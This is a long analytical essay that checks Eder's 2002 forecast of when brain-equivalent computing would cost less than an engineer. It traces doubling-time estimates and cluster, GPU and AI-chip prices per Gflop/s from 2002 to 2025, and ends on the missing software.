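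On this explanation, the factor of 20 was wrong for Eder's purpose. Nobody building a Beowulf cluster in 2002 would have ordered a huge chip that usually failed, because four small chips could do the same work for four times the price of one. The saving for a cluster would therefore be closer to a factor of four, plus whatever the new chips gained in speed.

Published figures for the cost of transistors also support Wasshuber. Gargini, of Intel, wrote in *The 2002 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS)* that the cost per function had fallen by 25 to 30 per cent a year on average, or a factor of 3.2 to 4.2 over four years. A talk summarized by the National Academies used the 1999 roadmap to project a fall of only about 18 per cent a year, or a factor of 2.2 over four years, though the speaker expected the 2001 edition to show a faster fall.

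But computing gets cheaper for reasons besides cheaper transistors. Nordhaus found that between 1982 and 2001 computer power grew 12 per cent a year faster than the number of transistors in a given area of chip. If computer power also outpaced the fall in transistor prices by that much, computing would become about 5 to 6.5 times cheaper in four years at Gargini's rates. The computing power a given sum buys would then double every 18 to 21 months, which is at or just beyond the optimistic end of Wasshuber's range.

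### What buyers could expect

Brown replied to Wasshuber by considering the speed a customer gets for a constant price, rather than the cost of making a chip. He estimated that this speed doubled every 16 months or so on average, with a range of 12 to 18 months. He considered a speedup over four years by a factor of anywhere from 8 to 32 plausible, and would have been very surprised by a factor of only five or six. Eder needed a factor of 13.2, which is well within the plausible range.

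The top of the range is hard to reconcile with the rest, however. Doubling every 16 months gives a factor of eight in four years, the bottom of the range, and even doubling every 12 months gives only 16. Brown went higher because progress is uneven. Speed jumps when a new family of processors comes out, by as much as a factor of two at the same clock rate, then climbs smoothly as the makers refine the design. Speed therefore grows much more than average in a four-year period that includes an extra jump. He expected one such jump within a year or two, when PCs moved to 64-bit processors, and thought it would nearly double speed by itself.

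This unevenness limits the accuracy of any forecast as short as Eder's, which spans 3.7 doublings. A jump worth one doubling moves the projected date by 16 months, which would hardly matter over 30 years.

Bob Drzyzgula, another member of the list, had tried to measure the doubling time a couple of years earlier. He took Intel's historical prices and the processors' scores on a standard test of whole-number arithmetic, and fitted a trend to each price level from $150 to $800. As he remembered it, the doubling time was 15 to 17 months, and shorter for cheaper processors. Extended far enough, these trends would lead to the absurd result that fast processors cost less than slow ones, so he used a single doubling time for all prices. He chose 18 months because the economists he was writing for were used to what he called the "18 month mythology". Brown was delighted with the analysis and asked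 to include it in his online book.

The pattern might have encouraged Eder, whose $81 Duron cost less than anything in Drzyzgula's range. But extending the trend down to that price would rely on the feature of the model that Drzyzgula had removed because it broke down.

### The rest of the node

Wasshuber, Brown and Drzyzgula all discussed processors, which made up 11 per cent of the price of Eder's node. Memory and disks for 100 TFlop/s cost $24.7 million in March 2002. Had their prices stayed the same, the machine would have cost far more than $3 million even if the processors had been free.

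Based on the prices that Warren and colleagues collected for 1996 and 2002, the amount of disk space a dollar bought had doubled every 10.6 months and the amount of memory every 14.4 months. If those trends continued, and everything else in the node followed Brown's 16-month trend, the machine would have cost about $3.7 million in March 2006 and $3 million that summer.

This is a better argument for Eder's date than the one he gave, because it doesn't need a 20-fold saving from AMD. But it assumes that the network kept pace with the processors, which Brown doubted, and it makes the forecast depend heavily on Eder's unexplained rule for storage.

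### Four months of prices

Eder had been recording prices himself, but his series was too short to establish how fast they were falling. The fall from $600 to $397 per Gflop/s in four months implies a doubling time of about 7 months, while the fall from $437 to $397 in the second half of that period implies about 14 months. Projected forward, the first rate puts the crossover in April 2004 and the second in September 2006.

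Small changes in the data would have shifted these results a lot. Memory accounted for $227 of the $710 node, so a 10 per cent change in memory prices moves the price per Gflop/s by about $13, a third of the total drop since January. Eder also priced the best node he could come up with each time, so some of the early fall may have come from choosing parts better.

Memory prices were an especially unreliable guide that winter. For *Trends in Computing (2011)*, Blok recorded the prices of PC parts every month from local Canadian shops' advertisements and calculated a doubling time for each, with a margin of error. He noted a huge "hiccup" in memory prices at the end of 2001, when Eder's series begins, and attributed it to apparent price fixing.

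Blok's records also show that a longer series can be misleading. In October 1995, the amount of memory a dollar bought was doubling every 53 months, give or take 9. The next month, the amount began to rise steeply as a monopoly on memory modules collapsed. The margin of error was calculated from past prices, so it did not account for this change.

### Nordhaus's long record

Nordhaus had much more data, covering 187 devices from mechanical calculators to the PCs of 2002, with a clerk adding by hand as the starting point. He measured speed in units of computer power. One unit is the ability to add 20 nine-digit numbers in a second, and he set a million units equal to 1 MIPS on a common benchmark.

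No single test suits both an adding machine and a PC, so Nordhaus linked several. For the oldest devices he used the time needed for an addition. For machines from the Second World War to about 1975 he used formulas that combine calculating speed with memory and the length of the numbers handled, and for later ones he used benchmark programs. He based the cost of computing mainly on the cost of owning the machine, and added an estimate of operating costs. He assumed interest at 10 per cent a year after inflation, depreciation at 20 per cent and 2,000 hours of use a year. Eder's machine would run more than four times as many hours, but Nordhaus applied the 2,000-hour figure to every device, so it has little effect on the trend.

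He then fitted a line to the logarithm of the price and let its slope change from decade to decade. From 1940 to 2002, the computing a dollar bought grew by close to 50 per cent a year, doubling about every 21 months. Growth was about 30 per cent a year between 1960 and 1980 (doubling every 32 months) and about 80 per cent after 1990 (every 14 months).

Eder's crossover would come in August 2006, only five months late, at the most recent of these rates, and in October 2008 at the long-term average. Which rate is better depends on whether the faster pace of the 1990s would continue. The slow period from 1960 to 1980 shows that a change of pace could last 20 years.

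The averages also depended on the data. Nordhaus's draft of July 2001, which covered 107 devices, put the average improvement since 1940 at 55 per cent a year, a doubling time of 19 months. AI Impacts restates this rate as a tenfold improvement roughly every five years. Eight months later, with 80 more devices in the data, the doubling time was 21 months.

Eder would have projected a far later date from official statistics. Before adjusting for inflation, the price index for computers in the American national accounts fell by 12 per cent a year between 1970 and 2002, while Nordhaus's price fell by 35 per cent a year. At 12 per cent a year, 3.7 doublings take 20 years, which puts the crossover in 2022. The gap is partly due to the official index including printers and other equipment that got cheaper more slowly. Nordhaus also thought that indexes built from the characteristics of components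 miss much of the gain in what computers can do. His benchmarks favoured demanding scientific work, and he found signs that speeds on ordinary office programs had improved significantly more slowly since 1992.

His most relevant measure for comparing a machine with an employee is the cost of computing in hours of labour. Since the days of hand calculation, the amount of computing that a dollar of constant value could buy had grown 600 billion times, while the amount that an hour's wages could buy had grown 4.7 trillion times, about eight times as much, because wages had risen faster than other prices. Spread over a century, that difference adds about 2 per cent a year to the rate at which computing gets cheaper relative to labour. This brings the crossover forward by only a month or two over four years, but over 50 years it would add nearly one and a half doublings to the computing an hour's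 wages could buy.

### A range of dates

The table starts from Eder's March 2002 price and keeps his break-even price of $3 million. The last column uses his upper 2003 estimate of the brain's computing power, which adds ten doublings.

| Doubling time | Basis | Crossover at 100 TFlop/s | Crossover at 100,000 TFlop/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 months | 20-fold fall in four years (Eder) | 2005 | 2014 |
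| 16 months | processor speed at constant price (Brown); middle of the fit to Intel prices (Drzyzgula) | 2007 | 2020 |
| 18 months | customary figure for Moore's law | 2007 | 2022 |
| 21 months | average for 1940–2002 (Nordhaus); fivefold fall in four years (Wasshuber) | 2008 | 2026 |
| 48 months | twofold fall in four years (Wasshuber) | 2017 | 2057 |

Only the doubling time in the first row is short enough for a crossover by March 2006. Eder's date was therefore optimistic, but if 100 TFlop/s was enough, most of the other doubling times delay the crossover by only one to three years. The sharpest disagreements among experts about chips account for a fairly small part of the uncertainty, unless costs fell by no more than half in four years.

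The estimate of the brain's computing power has a larger effect. Raising it from 100 to 100,000 TFlop/s delays the crossover by 13 years if the doubling time is 16 months and by 17 years if it is 21 months. A higher requirement adds more delay when doubling is slower, which is why the projected dates range from 2005 to 2057.

Correcting the other inputs pushes back every date in the table. Brown's factor of four for slow memory adds two doublings, and the running costs and depreciation that Eder left out add about two and a half. Together they widen the gap from 3.7 doublings to 8.2. At 18 months per doubling, the crossover at 100 TFlop/s comes in 2014 instead of 2007.

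### The restatement of January 2003

Ten months after his first forecast, Eder replaced the single date with a range. In the message that LaTorra quoted, he kept the break-even price of $3 million for a human-equivalent machine. Computing would therefore have to fall to $30,000 per TFlop/s if a brain needs 100 TFlop/s, or to $30 per TFlop/s if it needs 100,000. Eder expected computing to reach those prices in 5 and 20 years, respectively. Adding the seven years he allowed for deployment gave a range of 2015 to 2030 for the Singularity.

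He did not state a doubling time, but his figures imply the customary 18 months, since the two thresholds differ by a factor of 1,000, or ten doublings, and he placed them 15 years apart. In March 2002 he had implied 13 months, or 11 if AMD's plans worked out. Less than a year later, the slower rate had delayed his earliest date for affordable hardware by nearly two years, from the spring of 2006 to the beginning of 2008.

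The new version is more careful because it accounts for how little anyone knew about the brain, but its 15-year range reflects only that uncertainty. It uses single values for the doubling time, the $3 million and the seven years. With a doubling time of 21 months instead of 18, the same calculation would put the later threshold more than three years further off.

LaTorra found all the inputs too uncertain, but the only one he specifically criticised was the seven years. He thought the new machines might become productive much sooner after their arrival than PCs had, and cited an article by John Koza and two colleagues in that month's *Scientific American*. Koza's team had used a computer with 1,000 Pentium chips to evolve electronic circuits by a process modelled on mutation and natural selection. The process had duplicated 15 patented inventions, six of them patented since the start of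 2000.

The thousand Pentiums in that example are a small fraction of the 56,000 nodes in Eder's cluster, yet they were already doing a kind of work that companies pay engineers to do. Eder was estimating when computers would become cheaper than human labour for "general design tasks". If a specialized program can do one design task with much less hardware than a brain is supposed to need, the crossover for that task may come years earlier, and there may be no single date to forecast.

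### Moravec and Kurzweil

Moravec expected a $1,000 "brain" in the 2020s. Computing power per dollar would have to double 15.3 times for the price to fall that far from Eder's $39.7 million. That would happen in 2022 if each doubling took 16 months, in 2025 if it took 18 and in 2028 if it took 21. His forecast of a decade, unlike a forecast of a single year, therefore holds across the whole range of doubling times that most people considered reasonable.

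Moravec's projection is also more cautious than his description of the trend. He wrote that computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war and every 18 months in the 1980s, and seemed to be doing so every 12 months by the late 1990s. With a 12-month doubling time, Eder's machine would cost $1,000 in 2017. Moravec thought from the curve that doubling times might become even shorter, but he did not rely on this for his date.

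Moravec also disagreed with those who expected progress to stop. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were approaching 3 micrometres (3,000 nm), experienced engineers wrote many articles warning that progress would soon end. They expected chips to overheat, wires to interfere with one another, and stray atoms to ruin the smallest components. The industry solved these problems, often with methods that had existed in laboratories for years, and progress sped up. Similar warnings appeared in 1996, as features approached 0.1 micrometres (100 nm), and Moravec expected them to be just as premature.

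By 2002 at least one large manufacturer, AMD, also planned to go past that point, with 65 nm chips. The history is a reason to expect progress to continue for decades. It is less useful for judging Eder's forecast, which would fail if chips kept improving but their performance per dollar took 18 months to double instead of 13.

A $1,000 brain would arrive later on Kurzweil's estimate of the computing required. At Eder's price, that much computing cost $7.9 billion, so reaching $1,000 would take 22.9 doublings in computing per dollar. That would happen in 2025 at 12 months per doubling, or in 2032 at 16. The hundredfold saving he hoped for from specialized chips would remove 6.6 doublings and move the dates to 2018 and 2023. Kurzweil and Moravec could therefore agree on roughly when such a machine would be cheap, even though Kurzweil's figure for the brain is 200 times Moravec's.

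Kurzweil's date for the Singularity is much later than Eder's because he meant a different event. The encyclopedia article *Technological singularity* gives Kurzweil's date as 2045, when he expected machine intelligence to far exceed the combined brainpower of humanity. Eder's range was 2015 to 2030, and he required only that machines able to do an engineer's work had been affordable for seven years by then.

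## What hardware prices did after 2002

$3 million buys the 100 TFlop/s of Eder's March 2002 forecast at $30 per Gflop/s, and the 100,000 TFlop/s he allowed for in January 2003 at 3 cents per Gflop/s. Hardware reached $30 in 2007 or 2008 for 32-bit arithmetic, about two years after his original deadline. It reached 3 cents between 2017 and the mid-2020s, depending on the precision of the arithmetic and whether the price covers a chip or a whole computer.

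### The last clusters of ordinary processors

In August 2003 the group behind KLAT2 finished KASY0, a cluster of 128 PCs (and four spares) that cost $39,454. The University of Kentucky (2003) reported a Linpack speed of 471.5 Gflop/s with 32-bit numbers and 187.3 Gflop/s with 64-bit numbers, so each Gflop/s cost about $84 at 32-bit precision and about $210 at 64-bit. Any price per Gflop/s needs its precision and benchmark stated beside it, since precision alone changed KASY0's price per Gflop/s by 1.3 doublings.

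KLAT2 makes a good comparison because the same people built, priced and tested both machines. In the 39 months between them, the price per Gflop/s halved about every 13 months at both 32-bit and 64-bit precision, which was the pace required for Eder's forecast to hold. If that pace had continued, the 32-bit price would have reached $30 in the spring of 2005, before his deadline, and the 64-bit price in the summer of 2006, after it.

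However, KASY0 was a much more basic machine than Eder's. Each node had 512 MB of memory and no disks, according to the University of Kentucky's parts list. Without its disks, Eder's node would have cost $277 per Gflop/s instead of $397.

In January 2004, Rogers wrote in an SL4 thread whose heading gave the price as $165. If that figure follows Eder's method, the price had halved every 17 months since March 2002 and, at that rate, would have reached $30 in mid-2007.

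Measured prices then fell even more slowly. In April 2005, in the message that Mattox answered, Douglas Eadline, the editor of *ClusterWorld* magazine, announced that his cluster, Kronos, had set a record of $171 per Gflop/s. Kronos had eight cheap AMD processors. Its price per Gflop/s on 64-bit Linpack was less than a fifth below what KASY0 had achieved 20 months earlier. Mattox, KASY0's main designer, was surprised that anyone had taken so long to beat it. He also noticed that nobody had won the Gordon Bell prize for price and performance, an annual supercomputing award, in quite some time.

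Even the $171 figure for Kronos was slightly too low, because it left out the work of assembling the cluster. One of Kronos's builders pointed this out in another Beowulf list discussion, *standards for GFLOPS / power consumption measurement?*, and wanted separate records for self-assembled and ready-made clusters.

Joel Adams and a student, Tim Brom, set the next record at Calvin University with Microwulf, a cluster small enough to fit in a suitcase. In January 2007 its parts cost $2,470 and it ran 64-bit Linpack at 26.25 Gflop/s, which works out to $94 per Gflop/s. Calvin University reported that by August building it cost $1,256, or less than $48 per Gflop/s.

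A large ready-made cluster cost about twice as much. According to *a "microwulf" posted*, a message on the Beowulf list, Stanford University had paid $109 per Gflop/s for a machine that reached 15.5 TFlop/s. That price included a fast InfiniBand network, software, support and 50 terabytes of storage. At the same rate, 100 TFlop/s would have cost $10.9 million. By Eder's rule, Stanford would have needed about 30 times as much disk storage.

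### Why clock speeds stalled

Mattox blamed trouble with 90 nm chips for the slow progress. The trouble turned out to be lasting, because shrinking a transistor no longer allowed it to switch faster without extra heat. The power that a chip uses for switching is roughly:

**power = number of transistors × capacitance × voltage² × clock rate**

Capacitance here measures how much charge a transistor moves at a given voltage each time it switches. When manufacturers made every dimension 30 per cent smaller, twice as many transistors fitted on the same area. The capacitance and voltage of each transistor fell by 30 per cent, and the clock rate could rise by about 40 per cent. Together, these changes left the power used by that area almost unchanged. Robert Dennard of IBM and his colleagues described this rule in 1974, and for three decades it allowed manufacturers to sell faster processors that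 produced little extra heat.

By the mid-2000s manufacturers could not lower the voltage much further, because transistors designed for very low voltages leak current even when they are off. If the voltage stays the same, the other changes double the power. PC processors already used close to 100 watts, so manufacturers largely stopped raising the clock rate. They used the extra transistors for additional cores (complete processors on one chip) and wider arithmetic units.

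Eadline's figures for what $2,500 would buy show the change. In a message that Jeff, another cluster builder, quoted in late 2007, he compared three small clusters on 64-bit Linpack:

| Cluster | Processors | Clock rate | Processor released | Speed in Gflop/s | Price per Gflop/s at $2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kronos | 8 | 1.75 GHz | July 2004 | 14.90 | $168 |
| Microwulf | 4, with two cores each | 2.00 GHz | August 2005 | 26.25 | $95 |
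| Norbert | 4, with two cores each | 2.33 GHz | July 2007 | 45.55 | $55 |

The speed tripled, although the clock rate rose by only a third. Jeff, who had followed component prices for most of the year, found that an Intel processor with four cores gave the most Gflop/s for the money. AMD's processors cost about twice as much per Gflop/s because they did two operations per cycle, while Intel's did four.

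Eadline drew a line through his three data points and projected 80 Gflop/s by 2010, which would be $31 per Gflop/s. On that projection, 64-bit computing on ordinary processors would have reached Eder's first threshold about four years late.

### Graphics processors

A graphics processor, or GPU, draws a picture by repeating the same short calculation for millions of points, so its designers can fill the chip with hundreds of simple arithmetic units that share control circuits. An ordinary processor uses much of its area for cache and for circuits that run a single program quickly. Computer gamers had paid for the development of GPUs, much as office users had paid for the development of the processors in the first Beowulfs. In 2007 Nvidia, the leading maker, released tools that let programmers use GPUs for general calculations.

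In September 2002 the Space Simulator cost $2,700 per Gflop/s when running its gravity program. Astronomers with similar programs were among the first to benefit as hardware prices fell. In November 2008, *50.5 Mflops/dollar and 8.5 Tflops Cosmological N-body Simulation* (Hamada, Nitadori and colleagues) presented a cluster, costing about $168,000 in total, that did such work for $19.80 per Gflop/s. That figure excludes the extra operations that the GPU version of the program performs and an ordinary processor would not have needed.

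For this kind of program, the price had halved every 10 or 11 months for six years, faster than Eder's forecast required. The following year, the ACM, the professional society that runs the Gordon Bell prizes, gave a team led by Hamada the award for price and performance (ACM, 2009).

By November 2010 the same researcher had a machine of the size Eder had priced. *Astrophysical N-body simulation on a cluster of GPUs* (Hamada 2010) described DEGIMA, a cluster of 576 GPUs in 144 PCs at Nagasaki University. It simulated 3.3 billion particles at a sustained 190.5 TFlop/s, or 104.8 TFlop/s after the same kind of discount. The hardware cost $411,921, about a seventh of Eder's crossover price.

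In Hamada's breakdown, GPUs accounted for only $152,675 of that total, the PCs that housed them for $155,979, and the InfiniBand network for $103,268. The whole DEGIMA system cost $3.93 per corrected Gflop/s, but counting only the graphics cards would have given $1.46. Many later price figures cover only the chip or card.

Gravity simulations suit GPUs unusually well because each particle's data are used in many calculations, but results still depended on the method. Nakasato (2009), in *Astronomical Many Body Simulations On RV770*, got about 1 TFlop/s from a single AMD graphics chip by calculating the force between every pair of particles. With a tree method, which saves work by treating distant particles as groups, the price was $42 per Gflop/s. Nakasato reported this in April 2009, five months after Hamada's team had reported a price less than half as high.

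### When $3 million bought 100 TFlop/s

Eder's deadline was March 2006. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale between the prices of Kronos and Microwulf gives a 64-bit price of about $125 per Gflop/s for that month, so a 100 TFlop/s machine would have cost $12.5 million. The 32-bit price was probably closer to $50 per Gflop/s, or $5 million for the machine, if the gap between precisions was as large as on KASY0.

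The 32-bit price had fallen from Eder's $397 by a factor of eight in four years, the smallest drop Brown had considered plausible. But these clusters had hardly any disks. Eder's node cost $277 without disks, and from that price the drop was a factor of 5.5, just above the most Wasshuber expected and below the 13.2 Eder needed.

Prices fell to the $30 threshold soon afterwards. Microwulf's August 2007 price of $48 is for 64-bit arithmetic, and its processors could do twice as many 32-bit operations per cycle. If Linpack had run twice as fast in 32-bit arithmetic, the price would have been about $24. Nobody seems to have published that measurement, so August 2007 is an estimate of the earliest date. By November 2008, Hamada's team had demonstrated a price of $19.80 on a complete scientific program. Prices for 64-bit arithmetic probably reached the threshold in 2009 or 2010.

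Counting only hardware, the milestone Eder expected "within 4 years" took between five and a half and nearly seven years for 32-bit arithmetic. Projecting Nordhaus's average rate for 1940–2002 had given October 2008, which was close partly by luck, because nothing in the long-run record indicated that manufacturers would stop raising clock rates or that gaming hardware would make up the loss.

A machine built to Eder's full specification would have arrived later. His rule called for 100 terabytes of memory in a 100 TFlop/s cluster, and DEGIMA had 1.7 terabytes. Its PCs cost $1,083 each and held 12 GB, so enough of them to hold 100 terabytes would have cost $9 million. Memory modules alone would have been cheaper, but the rule also required 10,000 terabytes of disk. Scientists who built GPU clusters did without that much of either, as Brown had advised for disks.

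### Hall and Grace repeat the sum

In about 2009, J. Storrs Hall made a similar calculation in *Early retirement*, a blog post for the Foresight Institute, which promotes advanced technologies. He thought Moravec's figure of 100 trillion operations per second was a reasonable upper bound. The retina is probably highly optimized for its task, but it doesn't learn, and it has less wiring than the brain. He weighed these differences and felt comfortable "knocking off a factor of ten" to get a lower bound.

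Hall priced a trillion operations per second at $2,500, using Nvidia's Tesla GPUs in a system with enough memory, disk and communications to use them. At that price, hardware equivalent to a human brain cost between $25,000 and $250,000. His $2.50 per Gflop/s was realistic for a suitable program, since DEGIMA later cost $2.16 per Gflop/s before discounting its extra operations. Hall's upper figure was a twelfth of Eder's crossover price.

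Hall expected the price to drop to a few hundred dollars, or at most a few thousand, by 2020. This was a good forecast. In November 2020 a PC with three of Nvidia's RTX 3080 gaming cards cost about $2,800 and had a peak speed of 90 TFlop/s in 32-bit arithmetic. At that rate, his range of 10 to 100 TFlop/s cost about $320 to $3,200.

Grace repeated the calculation in April 2015 as a cost per hour. She estimated that 1 Gflop/s cost about $3 to buy, or roughly a ten-trillionth of a dollar per hour for each flop/s over a three-year working life. The computing power in Moravec's estimate, which she had converted to 3 × 10¹³ flop/s, therefore cost about $3 an hour. She commented that if the estimate was right and hardware mattered far more than software, "we would already be in the robot revolution".

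Computing had been getting ten times cheaper every four years, and from this Grace calculated that hardware had become cheaper than a $100-an-hour person in about 2009. The prices of measured machines suggest that this happened earlier, in 2007. Three years of continuous work at $100 an hour costs $2.6 million, and dividing that by 30,000 Gflop/s gives a break-even price of $88 per Gflop/s. Microwulf was close to that price in January 2007 and well below it by August. Grace's date is later because she started from a 2015 price of $3 per Gflop/s, which was high, given that DEGIMA had cost little more than that in 2010.

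Larger estimates of the brain's computing power gave later dates. At Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁶ operations per second, the computing cost $1,000 an hour and would fall to $100 in about four years. Computing for the three levels of brain emulation that the Future of Humanity Institute's experts found most plausible cost from $100,000 to $1 trillion an hour, and Grace expected these costs to reach $100 between 2027 and 2055. All these dates depend on prices continuing to fall tenfold every four years.

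### A slower trend and shorter numbers

That assumption soon looked doubtful. AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) found that the price of the cheapest 32-bit computing was falling tenfold only every 10 to 16 years, which means it halved every three to nearly five years. It used the peak speeds of GPUs at their launch prices and scores on a commercial benchmark called Passmark. The best Passmark scores per dollar doubled every 3.7 years. If prices fall tenfold every 10 to 16 years, the earliest of Grace's dates for emulation moves from 2027 to between 2045 and 2063.

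The researchers at AI Impacts often got unbelievable results when they ran calculations on their data, and looked for the errors behind them. They warned that any remaining errors were therefore likely to favour results they already found believable.

A popular list of record prices shows how easily this error can occur. AI Impacts' *Wikipedia history of GFLOPS costs* (2015) reproduces the list, with a warning that it mixes peak speeds with measured ones. In one entry, from March 2011, a $30,000 cluster of gaming hardware delivered a gigaflop for $1.80. The next entry is a PC with four AMD graphics cards at 75 cents in August 2012, and the last in that copy is a PC with three newer AMD cards at 3 cents in October 2017.

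The last two prices overstate how fast computing got cheaper, because the one for 2012 counts 64-bit operations and the one for 2017 counts 16-bit operations. They imply that the cost halved every 13 months, exactly the pace Eder had needed. With 32-bit numbers, the two PCs cost 19 cents and 5.4 cents per Gflop/s, so the price halved every 35 months, which agrees with the slow trend AI Impacts found.

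Neural networks are among the programs that can run faster by using shorter numbers. 16-bit numbers keep only about three significant digits, but because they are smaller, a chip can fetch and multiply more of them at once. Newer GPUs also have tensor cores, units that multiply whole blocks of numbers together. *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), a study of 47 chips by Epoch AI, a research group that measures progress in AI, found that moving from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores raised speed by a further factor of ten.

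When he wrote to SL4 in January 2004, Guillen expected short, low-precision numbers to be enough. AI developers have increasingly adopted faster, less precise formats, so a price series that tracks only one level of precision can miss much of the progress. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit speeds throughout and adjusts launch prices for inflation. This keeps the comparison consistent over time but excludes those newer formats.

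The slow memory that Brown complained about has become a more serious problem. Epoch AI's study found that the speed of AI chips doubled every 2.3 years, but the capacity and bandwidth of their memory doubled only every four. The data a chip can fetch for each operation therefore halved about every five and a half years. Using numbers with fewer bits helps a little, since each one takes up less memory.

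### When $3 million bought 100,000 TFlop/s

In October 2017, the PC with three AMD cards cost 2.7 cents per Gflop/s in 16-bit arithmetic, just below Eder's second threshold. The price covered the whole machine, but the speed used was its theoretical peak.

In 32-bit arithmetic, the date was about three years later. Nvidia launched the RTX 3080 in September 2020 at $699, with a peak of 29.8 TFlop/s, or 2.3 cents per Gflop/s for the card alone. The complete PC with three of these cards came to 3.2 cents per Gflop/s. The RTX 4090, released in 2022 at $1,599 with a peak of 82.6 TFlop/s, lowered the card's price to 1.9 cents per Gflop/s and made it easy to build a complete computer for less than 3 cents per Gflop/s.

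The chips that companies buy for AI cost far more than gaming cards. Epoch AI combined prices and sales of 24 types of chip, multiplying speeds by the length of the numbers in bits so that chips using different formats could be compared. Dividing its figures by 16 converts them to 16-bit arithmetic. On this basis, the average chip bought at the start of 2023 cost 2.9 cents per Gflop/s, falling to 1.1 cents at the end of 2025, in 2025 dollars. These figures use peak speeds and cover the chip or module, without the server around it. Some of the newest chips may reach their rated performance only with numbers shorter than 16 bits.

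Performance per dollar grew by 49 per cent a year over those three years, doubling every 1.7 years. The growth was uneven, as Brown would have expected, at 6 per cent a year until the middle of 2024 and then about 100 per cent as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. Google's TPU v6e cost less than half a cent per Gflop/s, but Epoch AI based that figure on what Google paid its manufacturing partners, which is less than an outside buyer would pay.

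The second threshold is harder to date for a whole system at sustained speed. If chips made up only 37 per cent of a system's cost, as in DEGIMA, the average price at the end of 2025 would be about 3.1 cents at peak speed and 6 cents for a program running at half that speed. The true figure is probably lower, because AI chips are so expensive that the rest of the server should make up a smaller share of the cost.

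AI hardware is far from the threshold when measured by its speed with 64-bit numbers. Nvidia's H100 costs about 39 cents per Gflop/s at its peak 64-bit speed of 67 TFlop/s, using the $26,000 price Epoch AI assumed for 2025. AI Impacts noticed in 2017 that the price of 64-bit computing on GPUs had stopped falling and then risen. Manufacturers seemed to be sacrificing 64-bit speed for speed with shorter numbers, which more of their customers wanted.

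| Date | Hardware | Price per Gflop/s | Arithmetic | Speed | Price covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2003 | KASY0 | $84 | 32-bit | Linpack | whole system |
| August 2003 | KASY0 | $210 | 64-bit | Linpack | whole system |
| April 2005 | Kronos | $171 | 64-bit | Linpack | whole system |
| January 2007 | Microwulf | $94 | 64-bit | Linpack | whole system |
| August 2007 | Microwulf | $48 | 64-bit | Linpack | whole system |
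| November 2008 | Hamada's first GPU cluster | $19.80 | mainly 32-bit | gravity program | whole system |
| November 2010 | DEGIMA | $3.93 | mainly 32-bit | gravity program | whole system |
| August 2012 | PC with four AMD cards | $0.19 | 32-bit | peak | whole system |
| October 2017 | PC with three AMD cards | $0.054 | 32-bit | peak | whole system |
| October 2017 | PC with three AMD cards | $0.027 | 16-bit | peak | whole system |
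| November 2020 | PC with three RTX 3080 cards | $0.032 | 32-bit | peak | whole system |
| Early 2023 | average AI chip | $0.029 | 16-bit equivalent | peak | chip only |
| Late 2025 | average AI chip | $0.011 | 16-bit equivalent | peak | chip only |

AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) used a break-even price of $2.6 million, close to Eder's. From its own comparison of communication speeds, AI Impacts estimated that matching the brain takes 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ flop/s, so hardware had to cost between 0.8 and 25 cents per Gflop/s to break even. It gave a 30 per cent chance that hardware was already cheap enough, and a 45 per cent chance that it would become so later but by 2040. Epoch AI's average for late 2025 is near the bottom of the 0.8 to 25 cent range, at least for chips at peak speed.

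Eder's January 2003 restatement, which placed the two thresholds in January 2008 and January 2023, was more accurate than his original forecast. The first date falls between Microwulf's cheaper rebuild and Hamada's GPU cluster, and the second is when the average AI chip cost 2.9 cents. Over the two decades, the price halved about every 18 months. But Eder was pricing complete computers, and the 2023 price is for bare chips working with numbers half as long as those Hamada's astronomers used.

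## Whether cheap hardware brought cheap machine work

Eder's calculation left out the cost of software. It implied that an employer could buy a machine to work as an engineer once 100 TFlop/s cost $3 million. Hardware reached that price by 2007 or 2008, but employers kept hiring engineers because nobody had a program that could do the job.

Computing power equal to Eder's lower estimate of the brain, 100 TFlop/s, now rents for only about 38 cents an hour. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?*, published in May 2026, puts the rent of an Nvidia H100 chip at $1.50 an hour and assumes that the chip sustains 40 per cent of its peak speed, or about 400 TFlop/s in 16-bit arithmetic. The rent has to cover power, space and staff, so the 38 cents includes the running costs Eder left out.

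The 100,000 TFlop/s at the top of his 2003 range costs $379 an hour, more than most engineers cost. At $120 an hour, a plausible cost for a software engineer, an employer can rent about 3 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, somewhat more than Kurzweil thought a brain needed. The software to do the engineer's work is still missing, and if the brain needs more than 3 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, the hardware is still too expensive as well.

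### The missing program

Brown raised the problem of software in his first reply to Eder. He thought intelligence was an algorithmic problem and doubted that more of anything would solve it. He said existing computers might already be capable of intelligence "if we only knew how". He also argued that neurons signal by slow chemistry, so a computer could compensate for having fewer connections by running faster.

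Brown also doubted that it made sense to price a computer against a person. Any computer already did far more work per second than a person in its own field, which was why people bought them. Someone with dice and a slide rule would have needed most of the Sun's remaining lifetime to make real progress on his physics computations. But a person still had to decide what to compute, so Brown saw computers as amplifiers of human ability. One person with a computer might replace many people at certain tasks, but he could not foresee computers replacing that person too until they were self-aware and could think up work of their own.

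Brown's view makes little difference to the break-even price. If a machine and one professional together do the work of five, the employer saves four salaries instead of five, and the most the machine can cost falls from $3 million to $2.4 million. But the program becomes much easier to write, because it has to help an engineer rather than replace one.

A year before Eder's message, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had told SL4 that software would be the limiting factor (*Human-level software crossover date*, 2001). He tried to estimate how much software the brain contains, starting from the human genome, which holds about 750 megabytes. If 2 per cent of the genome is useful and 30 per cent of that specifies the brain, the brain's design takes up 20 million base pairs. Each base pair is one of four possibilities, or two bits, so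 the total is 5 megabytes.

He then divided the cortex into about 600 regions with 40 working parts each, or roughly 25,000 in all, which leaves some 200 bytes of genetic instructions per part. A programming team that knew exactly what it was doing would face 600 large subprojects. To run the result, a computer would have to call 200 million short procedures every hundredth of a second. At his figure of 20 instructions per procedure, that is 4 × 10¹¹ instructions per second, 1/250 of Moravec's estimate. If one instruction counts as one flop, the hardware would have cost about $160,000 at Eder's price, so on these numbers its price had fallen below the $3 million crossover before Eder wrote.

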